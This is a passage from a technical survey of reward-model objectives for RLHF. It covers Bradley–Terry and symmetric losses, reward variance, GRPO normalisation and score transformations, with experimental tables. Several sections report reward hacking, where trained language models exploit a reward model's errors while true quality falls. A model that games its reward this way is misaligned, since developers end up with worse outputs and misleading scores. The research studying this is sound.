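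The gradients of the two losses suggest another explanation. When all scores are zero, both losses raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's with a gradient of magnitude 0.5, so training starts in the same direction. The gradients diverge as the scores grow. If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the BT loss raises the first and lowers the second with a gradient of magnitude 0.27. The classifier's loss raises the first with 0.12 and lowers the second with 0.73, because it also pulls the midpoint of the two scores towards zero. This limits how far scores can drift from prompt to prompt, and it may keep a network from fitting wrong labels too closely.

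Sun and colleagues used the same untuned learning rate and stopping rule for both networks because they wanted to compare methods rather than engineering. If the BT network needed stronger regularisation on noisy labels, tuning could shrink the classifiers' lead.

### Labels that compare answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues used the same set-up to test their proposal to have annotators compare answers to different prompts. With 40,000 labels at k = 1, comparing randomly matched prompt-response pairs led to better best-of-500 picks than comparing two answers to the same prompt. This held for all three reward models.

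To find out why, they built two artificial datasets. The simulated annotator ranked the 10 responses to each training prompt. In one dataset, the pair to be labelled was the two middle-ranked responses, and in the other it was the best and the worst. When the paired responses were similar, training on same-prompt pairs often produced a reward model that barely improved on random picks, while cross-prompt labels helped a great deal. When the responses were far apart, cross-prompt labels helped little but did no evident harm.

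Label accuracy probably explains much of this. If rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the expected figures at k = 1 are as follows:

| Pair from the same prompt | Average reward gap | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two middle responses of ten | 0.25 | 56% |
| Two random responses | 1.13 | 72.5% |
| Best and worst of ten | 3.08 | 94% |

Labels on the middle pairs are close to random, so a reward model can learn little from them. Pairing responses to different prompts adds the differences between those prompts to each comparison, which makes the labels more accurate.

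Sun and colleagues report that random pairs had about the same average reward gap as the middle pairs, and conclude that ordinary preference data also suffers from responses that are too alike. If rewards are Gaussian, however, the average gap should be more than four times as large for random pairs as for middle pairs. Perhaps the two gaps only look similar next to the much larger gap between the best and worst responses. In that case the middle pairs exaggerate the problem that developers face, though the result for random pairs still favours cross-prompt labels.

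The simulation also doesn't test whether people agree on what "better" means when comparing responses to different prompts, which is the main doubt about such comparisons. The experiments therefore show that accurate cross-prompt labels are useful, but not that people can provide them.

### Symmetric losses on handwritten digits

Nishimori and colleagues tested whether symmetric losses, such as the sigmoid and ramp losses, are more robust to wrong labels than the BT loss. Their first task uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. The true reward of an image is its digit, so a 7 has a higher reward than a 3. They drew 10,000 training pairs with different digits, labelled them with the BT model, and then flipped up to 40% of the labels at random. They trained an image-recognition network on each version for 100 epochs, or passes through the data.

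The table shows how often the network gave the larger digit the higher score on 1,000 test pairs, averaged over five seeds. The first column of percentages is the share of training labels that favour the larger digit, assuming all digits are equally common. It starts at 91% because the BT model already produces some wrong labels, mostly for neighbouring digits.

| Labels flipped | Correct training labels | Logistic (BT) | Hinge | Unhinged | Sigmoid | Ramp |
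|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 92.2 |
| 10% | 83.1 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 89.9 |
| 20% | 74.9 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| 30% | 66.6 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 | 82.2 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 |

With 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid and ramp losses outperformed the BT loss by more than 10 points, and the standard deviations across seeds were below 2 points. Both also did slightly better than the BT loss when no labels were flipped.

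The BT and hinge results almost match the share of correct training labels at every noise level. This suggests that these networks memorised the wrong labels instead of averaging them out, which is plausible after 100 passes through only 10,000 pairs. The sigmoid and ramp losses have almost no gradient on badly misordered pairs, so flipped labels have little effect once a network has learned the digits. Stopping the BT training earlier might have had a similar effect. The gap in the table therefore comes partly from long training on few labels, and may be much smaller in other conditions.

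Symmetry alone does not guarantee good results. The unhinged loss is symmetric, and its accuracy fell the least with up to 30% of labels flipped, but it was by far the least accurate on unflipped labels. Accuracy with the sigmoid and ramp losses also fell by more than 20 points between no flips and 40% flips, although in theory random flips do not change which reward model has the lowest average symmetric loss over unlimited data. Flipping 40% of labels shrinks the difference in average loss between any two reward models to a fifth of its size, so telling them apart takes roughly 25 times as many labels.

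### Symmetric losses in language models

Nishimori and colleagues then tried the losses on Llama 3.2 3B, using 20,000 pairs each from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH) and from UltraFeedback. Human annotators provided the original labels for HH and GPT-4 provided them for UltraFeedback, so only the added flips were simulated. They fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses and then trained it directly on the pairs for one epoch, without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each generated answer was more helpful than a reference answer. The table gives the percentage of wins.

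| Dataset | Labels flipped | Logistic | Logistic–sigmoid mixture | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | None | 84.5 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| HH | 20% | 81.8 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| HH | 30% | 81.5 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| HH | 40% | 79.6 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback | None | 60.3 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.3 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 57.0 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
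| UltraFeedback | 40% | 55.5 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 60.7 |

In all eight rows, the logistic loss was significantly worse than the best method (t-test, 5% level). The mixture comes from an earlier method called ROPO. At 30% and 40% flips, the sigmoid loss significantly outperformed it on UltraFeedback but not on HH. Nishimori and colleagues also tested two versions of the logistic loss that correct for noise, but neither clearly improved on the plain loss, even though both were given the true flip rate.

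The 10 seeds used in the t-tests control the sampling of answers at test time and not the training, so the tests do not show whether the differences would hold if the models were retrained.

With 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss leads by 5.2 points on UltraFeedback and 2.5 on HH. More than half of that lead, 3.0 and 1.3 points respectively, is also there when no labels are flipped. The original labels may contain errors that the sigmoid loss handles better. But all methods used β = 0.1, and Tang and colleagues found that the best β can differ about tenfold between losses, so part of the lead may come from using a β that suits the sigmoid loss.

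Noise did much less damage here than on MNIST. With 40% of labels flipped, results with the logistic loss fell by about 5 points on each dataset, compared with 31 on MNIST. Training for a single epoch gives the model little opportunity to memorise wrong labels. The fine-tuning on chosen responses probably also accounts for many of the wins, but how many is unknown because the results do not include the win rate before preference training.

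In both tasks, every pair's label is equally likely to be flipped. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators make more mistakes when two responses are similar, as the simulated annotator of Sun and colleagues does. Uniform flips put the BT loss at a particular disadvantage because they produce errors on pairs with large reward gaps, where the BT model predicts almost none.

### More labels, other errors and tests of scale

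A larger dataset can make up for some noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models of several sizes on 300,000 simulated labels drawn from the BT model, of which 33.6% differed from the noiseless choice. Each noisy run had the same starting parameters and comparisons as a noiseless run, so only the labels differed. The paper's theory predicts that noisy labels lead to the same trend as noiseless ones, but only with more comparisons. The noisy runs did follow this trend, though slightly less closely. This fits the view that random errors mainly slow learning, so the differences between losses at 10,000 or 40,000 labels might shrink with more data.

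Simulated errors can also damage the scale more than the order. Using data in which annotators rate how strongly they prefer a response, Afsharrad and colleagues simulate two kinds of error, applying each to between 25% and 100% of the training labels. One moves a rating up or down one level, so a strong preference stays fairly strong. The other replaces the rating with a random one, which can reverse the choice. These two kinds of error cannot be distinguished in a study that uses only binary labels.

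A simulation can detect a loss of scale only by comparing the learned scores directly with the true rewards. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) makes this comparison using artificial prompts and responses, each a list of 10 random numbers. Every response has a true reward and a true variance, so annotators disagree more about some responses than about others. The label for each pair is the average of five simulated votes, so it is 0.8 if four of the five favour the first response.

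The paper reports the Spearman and Pearson correlations between learned scores and true rewards. Spearman correlation uses only ranks, while Pearson correlation also depends on the spacing between values. For example, if the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the learned scores are 2, 1.8 and 0, the Spearman correlation is 1 but the Pearson correlation is 0.91.

The simulation compared a BT reward model with a Gaussian model, which predicts a mean and a spread for each response, and with a version of the Gaussian model guided by two "anchors". The anchored version did best overall at predicting choices, giving accurate probabilities, and recovering the true rewards and their variances. It became less accurate as noise in the anchors grew, but remained clearly better than the plain Gaussian model. All three models are trained to predict choice probabilities, so the experiment does not show how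 much information about reward scale a purely order-based objective would lose.

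## Reinforcement learning runs that keep the order and change the scale

Reinforcement learning runs can detect a loss of scale that best-of-N tests cannot. A researcher can take one reward, change the gaps between its scores without changing their order, and train the same language model on both versions. Unlike a comparison of optimal policies, these runs also show the effect of the gaps on how fast the model improves, which matters because real training stops long before the optimum.

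### Reward variance and the speed of training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this speed through reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to responses sampled from the language model in training. If y and y′ are two independent samples, it equals half their average squared gap:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

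For three equally likely responses, the scores 2, 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.67, and the scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0 have a variance of 0.0067. The unevenly spaced scores 2, 1.8 and 0 have a variance of 0.81, which is higher than that of the true rewards in the earlier example, so a high variance does not mean the scale is right.

Low variance makes the training objective flat. The simplest policy has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each response and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. If $\bar r$ is the average score under the policy, the slope of the expected score in the direction of $\theta_y$ is

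$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

The squared length of the gradient is the sum of $\pi(y)^2(r(y)-\bar r)^2$. This cannot exceed the reward variance, which is the sum of $\pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)^2$, so the gradient's length is at most the standard deviation of the scores. The KL penalty does not help at first, because its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference model. Razin and colleagues use a similar bound for language models that generate one token at a time, and show that the gradient also cannot grow quickly while the variance is low.

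From this they derive a minimum training time. Let t be the time until the expected reward on a prompt has risen by a chosen amount. Then

$$t \;\ge\; C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where C depends on the chosen amount, the penalty weight β, the maximum length of a response, and how strongly the network's outputs react to its parameters. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward used in training. Dividing all scores by ten divides the variance by 100 and raises the bound by a factor of 4.6. For the simplest policy, the proof gives an inverse square root instead of an inverse cube root, so the bound rises tenfold. Both results assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. They do not make a common factor a serious problem, since a developer can often compensate with a higher learning rate and a lower β.

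Accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model orders correctly, does not determine the variance. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. In their construction, the accurate model's scores all lie in an interval of width 1/T, so their variance is at most 1/T² and the training time grows at least in proportion to T. The inaccurate model gives one good response a score of 1 and all other responses scores near 0, mostly in the wrong order. Training then finds the good response in a time at most proportional to the inverse of its initial probability. The proof covers only the simplest policy. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it would never do worse with the accurate model.

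Reward variance also depends on the language model. If a reward model singles out one kind of response, its rewards have high variance for a language model that often writes that kind of response and almost none for one that rarely does. Razin and colleagues prove that different language models can therefore need different reward models.

### A perfectly accurate reward model with compressed gaps

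In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model that they had first fine-tuned on example answers. ArmoRM, a public reward model, supplied the true reward. They used it to relabel 80% of the UltraFeedback training prompts, trained five reward models on those labels with the BT loss, and kept the remaining 8,284 prompts for reinforcement learning. The five models differ in how many of their training pairs came from the language model ("on-policy" pairs) rather than from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model ranks answers in the same order as ArmoRM for every prompt, but the gaps between its rewards are much smaller on some prompts. The table gives the properties of each model.

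| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Same order as the true reward, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

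The training algorithm was RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the average of the others. These runs sampled two responses per prompt, so the strength of each update was proportional to the gap between their scores. Training on the compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

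After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.834 with reward variance and at −0.283 with on-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy on both kinds of responses predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.940. These correlations appear to cover only six reward models, excluding the true reward. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Among the five learned models, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together, so the contrast between the two measures depends heavily on the compressed model.

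Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller language model, Pythia-1B, and the link between variance and true reward was weaker each time:

| Set-up | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, another reward model as the true reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
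| Pythia-1B, scores normalised differently | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

Variance predicted gains in the reward used for training much better, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. Variance is therefore good evidence of how fast training will raise that reward, but weaker evidence that the model's outputs will get better.

Longer training favoured accurate reward models. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the language model began to exploit their mistakes (reward hacking). Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback responses but not on the language model's own were especially prone to this. The language model trained on the compressed scores also reached the same true reward with a much smaller KL divergence from its starting point than those trained on less accurate scores. A developer short of computing time might therefore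 prefer a less accurate reward model with high variance, while one who wants to keep the language model close to the reference model might prefer the accurate one.

### Why a common factor does not restore the gaps

Razin and colleagues built the compressed model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts and leaving the other half unchanged. Before training, they put all reward models on the same scale by scoring 5,000 responses to 500 prompts with each model, then subtracting that model's overall mean from every score and dividing by its overall standard deviation. This would undo a compression that affected all prompts equally, but no common factor can correct both halves here, just as no single β suited both prompts in the earlier example.

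The variance of 0.111 is therefore an average of almost zero on half of the prompts and about 0.22, close to the true reward's 0.256, on the other half. In effect, the language model trained on the true reward for half of the prompts and received almost no signal on the rest. The experiment shows that uneven scale between prompts slows training even when every prompt's responses are in the right order. It does not test uneven spacing within a prompt. The compressed model keeps the order of responses within each prompt, which meets the weaker condition that best-of-N requires. But it changes the order of responses to different prompts, so it does not meet the full condition that Sun and colleagues set for order consistency.

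The normalisation also affects the comparison with the true reward. It sets the total variance of each reward model's scores to 1, and the table shows the share of that variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM this share is only 26%, because its average score varies a lot from prompt to prompt. RLOO doesn't use the differences between prompts, but dividing by a standard deviation that includes them shrinks the differences it does use. This may partly explain why training on the true reward started slowly.

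The last row of the correlation table comes from a check that divided rewards by their typical spread within prompts instead. Every reward model then starts with the same average variance, so differences in average variance can't explain differences in speed. The original variance figures still correlated at 0.936 with gains in the training reward. Those figures probably also reflect other differences between the reward models, such as how evenly the signal is spread over prompts or how similar their training data were to the language model's own responses.

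In preliminary runs, multiplying all rewards by a constant did not change the results. Razin and colleagues point out that the constant also multiplies the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples. Their optimiser, Adam, is another likely reason. It divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels the constant, except for its effect on the balance between the rewards and the KL penalty.

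All five learned reward models were trained with the BT loss, and their variances still differed by a factor of two, so these runs do not show that the BT loss avoids the problem. An objective that only counts correctly ordered pairs would constrain the scale of each prompt's scores even less, but the experiment did not include a reward model trained that way.

### What dividing by the standard deviation removes

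Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, rescales the scores separately for each prompt. It samples a group of G responses and gives each one an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Multiplying all of a prompt's scores by 0.001 leaves these advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constant that some implementations add to the denominator. GRPO would therefore undo almost all of the effect of compressing the reward model's scores. Razin and colleagues did not test this. Their GRPO runs used four public reward models, each with three language models, for two epochs. The table gives the gain in true reward.

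| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.131 | 0.290 | 0.150 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.067 | 0.281 | 0.159 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.101 | 0.274 | 0.139 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.080 | 0.279 | 0.140 |

GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest reward variance for all three language models, but it produced the largest gain for Pythia-1B. Its gain for Llama-3.2-1B was at least as large as any other, though the differences there were within the noise. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the lowest accuracy for all three language models. It gave the largest gains in the reward used for training but not in the true reward. The runs support the claim that the best reward model depends on the language model, but they do not show that higher variance leads to better results under GRPO.

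With two responses per prompt, GRPO gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of +1 and the other −1, regardless of the gap between their scores. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives the resulting objective, which depends only on which response in each pair scores higher. Razin and colleagues describe only one group size, two responses per prompt. If they also used it for GRPO, those runs used only the order of the scores.

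Larger groups keep the relative spacing within a prompt. In a group of three, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, while 2, 1.8 and 0 become 0.82, 0.59 and −1.41. In the second case, the middle response gets almost as strong a push as the best one, though its advantage should be zero. For rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates that dividing by the group's standard deviation shifts the balance training settles on between two answers by up to 0.19. The shift does not consistently grow or shrink with group size, and trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the calculated balance.

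Equalising reward scales across prompts is useful if the differences in scale are an accident of reward model training, but harmful if they reflect real differences in response quality. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, although the second group's responses are nearly equal in quality. In the paper's test, subtracting the mean and multiplying by a fixed factor of 6 led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward than dividing by the standard deviation.

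*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a similar result with a BT-style reward model. Removing the division made responses more varied and improved their quality, measured by win rates on two benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that when responses are about equally good, their scores differ mostly because of noise, and the division magnifies that noise to the size of a real difference. The division made little difference when rewards for right and wrong answers were reliable. Both studies suggest that the size of score differences between prompts contains useful information, though neither tests whether the BT loss is the best way to learn it.

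### Training on ranks alone

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether order is enough for reinforcement learning. It replaces GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced ranks, from +2 for the best response in a group to −2 for the worst. Any increasing transformation of the scores, even a different one for each prompt, leaves training unchanged. Choi and colleagues discard the gaps between scores because, they argue, reward models trained with the BT loss predict which response is better more reliably than how much better it is.

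The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on summarisation and chat with a Skywork reward model and groups of eight responses. Training on ranks gave higher average rewards than GRPO throughout, and a language model judge preferred the rank-trained models' responses at most checkpoints. On summarisation, the largest rank-trained model matched GRPO's final validation reward by step 100, and its responses at that step won 52% of comparisons with the final GRPO model's.

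Part of this speed may come from larger updates. With G responses, the average squared advantage is 1 under GRPO and $\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$ under the rank-based method, which is 1.71 for G = 8. Rank-based advantages are then about 31% larger in root mean square, which makes the KL penalty relatively weaker. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves away from the reference model faster. Comparing the methods at equal step counts therefore favours ranks, and comparing them at equal KL divergence would be fairer. Still, discarding the reward gaps did no visible harm in these runs, which is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning needs the BT scale.

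*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory of Razin and colleagues more literally. Its method adjusts the scores in each group to maximize their variance while preserving their mean and order and keeping them within fixed limits. The solution moves the top scores to the upper limit and the bottom scores to the lower limit, with at most one value in between. For example, if four equally likely responses score 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the limits are 0 and 1, the adjusted scores are 1, 0.6, 0 and 0. The method never reverses a pair, but it can lose some of the order by creating ties, as it does here with the last two responses.

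Yang and colleagues report that this trains faster than ordinary GRPO. The speedup probably comes from the change in spacing, which turns graded scores into something close to pass or fail. The higher variance is unlikely to be the direct cause, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels it.

### Transformations that flatten high scores

Other methods keep a reward model's gaps in one range and shrink them in another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a transformation by calling a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response. If the BT model holds, the probability of this is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. They want the trained model to produce responses in proportion to this probability, raised to the power 1/β, times their probability under the reference model. The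 solution of the KL-regularised problem has this form if the reward is

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The transformed score u rises almost one for one with r well below the reference score and soon flattens above it. Suppose two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. At β = 1, the raw BT scores multiply the odds of the better one over the other by about 10, and the transformed scores multiply them by about 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model can't reliably tell two such responses apart, and that people would see little difference between them.

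The tests of the transformation used a small PaLM 2 language model and reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For helpfulness, the reference score was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Training runs covered many values of β, so the original and transformed rewards could be compared at equal KL divergence. The transformed reward had the higher win rate at every level of KL divergence. It also led to fewer signs of reward hacking, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. Retuning β cannot explain these results, so they are the clearest evidence here that changing the spacing between scores while keeping their order changes the outcome.

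The reference score has to suit the prompt, because the BT loss leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score made results worse, since the log-sigmoid then flattens at an arbitrary point. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts.

The transformation also changes how rewards add up. Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another with probability 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. Their raw scores have almost the same sum, but the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. This changes the order of the combined scores, so it also affects best-of-N, where the transformed sum again did better.

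In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the sigmoid itself as the reward, averaging $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ over several responses from the reference model. This average estimates the probability of beating a random reference response, so it is a form of win rate. They trained Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. The table shows how often a judge model chose the trained model's response over the starting model's, after correcting for length.

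| Change to the scores | Effect on gaps within a prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.1% |
| Subtract running mean, divide by running standard deviation | common factor | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the mean | ties at both ends | 0.0% |
| Rescale by running minimum and maximum | common factor | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of Wang and colleagues | shrinks gaps at the top | 47.6% |
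| Sigmoid of the centred score | shrinks gaps at both ends | 70.8% |

The two changes that apply a common factor at each point in training both keep the order and relative spacing of the scores, but they had opposite results. Most of the improvement over raw scores therefore does not require a nonlinear transformation. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum keeps the scores roughly between 0 and 1, which gives the KL penalty more weight and makes the critic's task easier. Fu and colleagues used a very small penalty weight of 0.005 in this comparison, and in a separate test, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Tuning β for each method, as Wang and colleagues did, might have shown much smaller differences.

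They also found that the reward model's predicted probability of a response beating the reference matched the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, but was a poor guide to quality above that. Flattening high scores therefore removes the least reliable part of the scale. *Llama 2*-style margins would do the opposite by spreading scores further apart.

The benefit of applying a sigmoid to the scores depends on the algorithm. Under PPO, training on raw scores collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, while the sigmoid version stayed stable. Under GRPO, which has no critic and already standardises scores, the effect was smaller. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate on raw scores fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 late in training, while the sigmoid version ended near 0.62. With Qwen3-4B, raw scores ended slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues report little effect on the best checkpoint of each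 run, so the main gain is more time to stop training before the win rate falls.

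## Comparisons of objectives on real preference labels

Researchers who train reward models on labels from people or a strong language model test them on benchmarks instead of against a known true reward. The most common benchmark, RewardBench, pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt, in four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning). A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better response higher, whatever the gap, so accuracy on RewardBench measures only order. Each pair also has a single right answer, so if 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the benchmark counts one of the two orders as a mistake and does not record that 40% disagreed.

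The main studies compare the Bradley–Terry loss with modified versions of it and with methods that also learn from ratings. They leave out the sigmoid loss, the ramp loss and win-probability classifiers, which did best on noisy labels in simulations.

### A distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over the ratings 1 to 9. A language model reads a response with grading instructions, and its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next token form the distribution. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the distributions for the chosen and the rejected response, training maximises the logarithm of

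$$P(\text{chosen rated higher}) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_c(i) \sum_{j<i} p_r(j)$$

The reward is the average rating. Like BT training, this method maximises the likelihood of the observed choices, but under a different model of how choices arise. Two scores can differ by at most 8.

Equal ratings count as a failure, so when annotators split evenly, the likelihood is highest if the two responses never tie. If both responses are certain to get a 5, each beats the other with probability zero. Ties never happen if, for example, one response always gets a 5 and the other is equally likely to get a 1 or a 9. The average ratings are then equal, as they should be, but the spread of a distribution doesn't reliably show which response divides people.

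In the most controlled test, the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on the same 130,000 pairs with each loss. The BT version scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower across the benchmarks. The paper also reports an average of 74.2 for its own model and 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter BT model from DeepSeek. These two models have different base models, so this much larger gap is weak evidence about the effect of the loss.

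In a smaller experiment, six experts graded role-play responses as good, normal or bad, and a grade counted only if at least two agreed. The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,000 graded items, with or without an equal amount of ungraded general data. One baseline multiplied the BT loss by 1, 3 or 10, depending on how far apart the two responses' grades were. The last method in the table pushes each response's distribution towards the ratings that match its grade, such as 7 to 9 for good. The test had 500 questions with 5 to 10 responses each.

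| Objective | Pairs in the right order | Top response graded good | Pairs, with general data | Top response, with general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT loss | 70.4% | 48.6% | 73.8% | 51.2% |
| BT loss with weights | 71.0% | 49.3% | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| Distribution over ratings | 71.3% | 49.4% | 74.4% | 54.1% |
| Distribution with grades | 72.1% | 50.7% | 75.8% | 55.8% |

With 500 questions, the top-response figures have a standard error of about 2 points, so most differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. With general data, the weighted BT loss ordered more pairs correctly than the distribution without grades. Adding that data raised the BT model's pair accuracy by 3.4 points, more than any change of objective did.

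Grades helped consistently here, but less consistently when GPT-4o supplied them for general data. The GPT-4o grades changed the average benchmark score by −0.3 to +0.7 points across four model sizes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* suggests that this is because the automatic grades are noisy.

### Learning from choices and ratings together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two output layers on one network. One layer produces a single score and learns from choices with the BT loss. The other predicts ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The training objective adds the two losses:

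$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) \;+\; \big\|R(x',y')-\text{ratings}\big\|^2$$

R is the list of predicted ratings, and the rated response y′ to prompt x′ need not come from the comparison data. The ratings have a fixed level and scale, but the BT loss does not determine the level of each prompt's scores.

The choices came from Unified-Feedback, which combines several public preference datasets. The runs with 400,000 choices used ratings from UltraFeedback, where GPT rated 240,000 responses. The runs with 40,000 choices used ratings from HelpSteer2, where people rated 20,000 responses. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

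| Base model and choices | BT alone | BT layer, joint | Ratings alone | Ratings layer, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | – | – | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | – | – | 66.0 | 79.9 |

With the smaller base model, training on ratings alone gave a much worse order than training on comparisons with the BT loss. But adding ratings to the comparisons improved the order of the BT scores by 4.6 and 6.8 points. Part of this gain may come from more data, because the joint model was also trained on the rated responses and the BT baseline was not.

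To remove that advantage, Zhang and colleagues ran another experiment in which they kept only rated responses that also appeared in their 80,000 Skywork comparisons, so joint training added ratings but no new text. They then used the reward models for best-of-N and for training Gemma 2B with PPO, on prompts from a different dataset, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to judge true quality. The jointly trained BT score led to better responses than any competing method in both uses. This suggests that ratings help even when a developer uses only the order of the final scores, though the judge was itself trained on preference data.

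In a separate PPO run on prompts like those in the training data, the plain BT model showed reward hacking. The judge's score rose slowly and then fell, while the BT model's own score kept rising. With the joint model, the judge's score rose throughout.

Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit by arguing that the shared parameters can be estimated more precisely from two sources of labels than from one, so both layers should have smaller errors. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so an error of 0.4 in a score gap shifts the predicted choice probability by at most 0.1. The argument depends on one set of network parameters being right for both tasks, which may not be true if raters and choosers apply different standards.

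They also prove that a response's average predicted rating is at least $c\,r-\varepsilon$, where $r$ is the response's BT score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. They conclude that a strong BT layer can guide the ratings layer's preferences. But this lower bound, like Sun and colleagues' bound on classifier logits, doesn't imply that the two layers rank responses in the same order.

### Training steps that grow with the distance between responses

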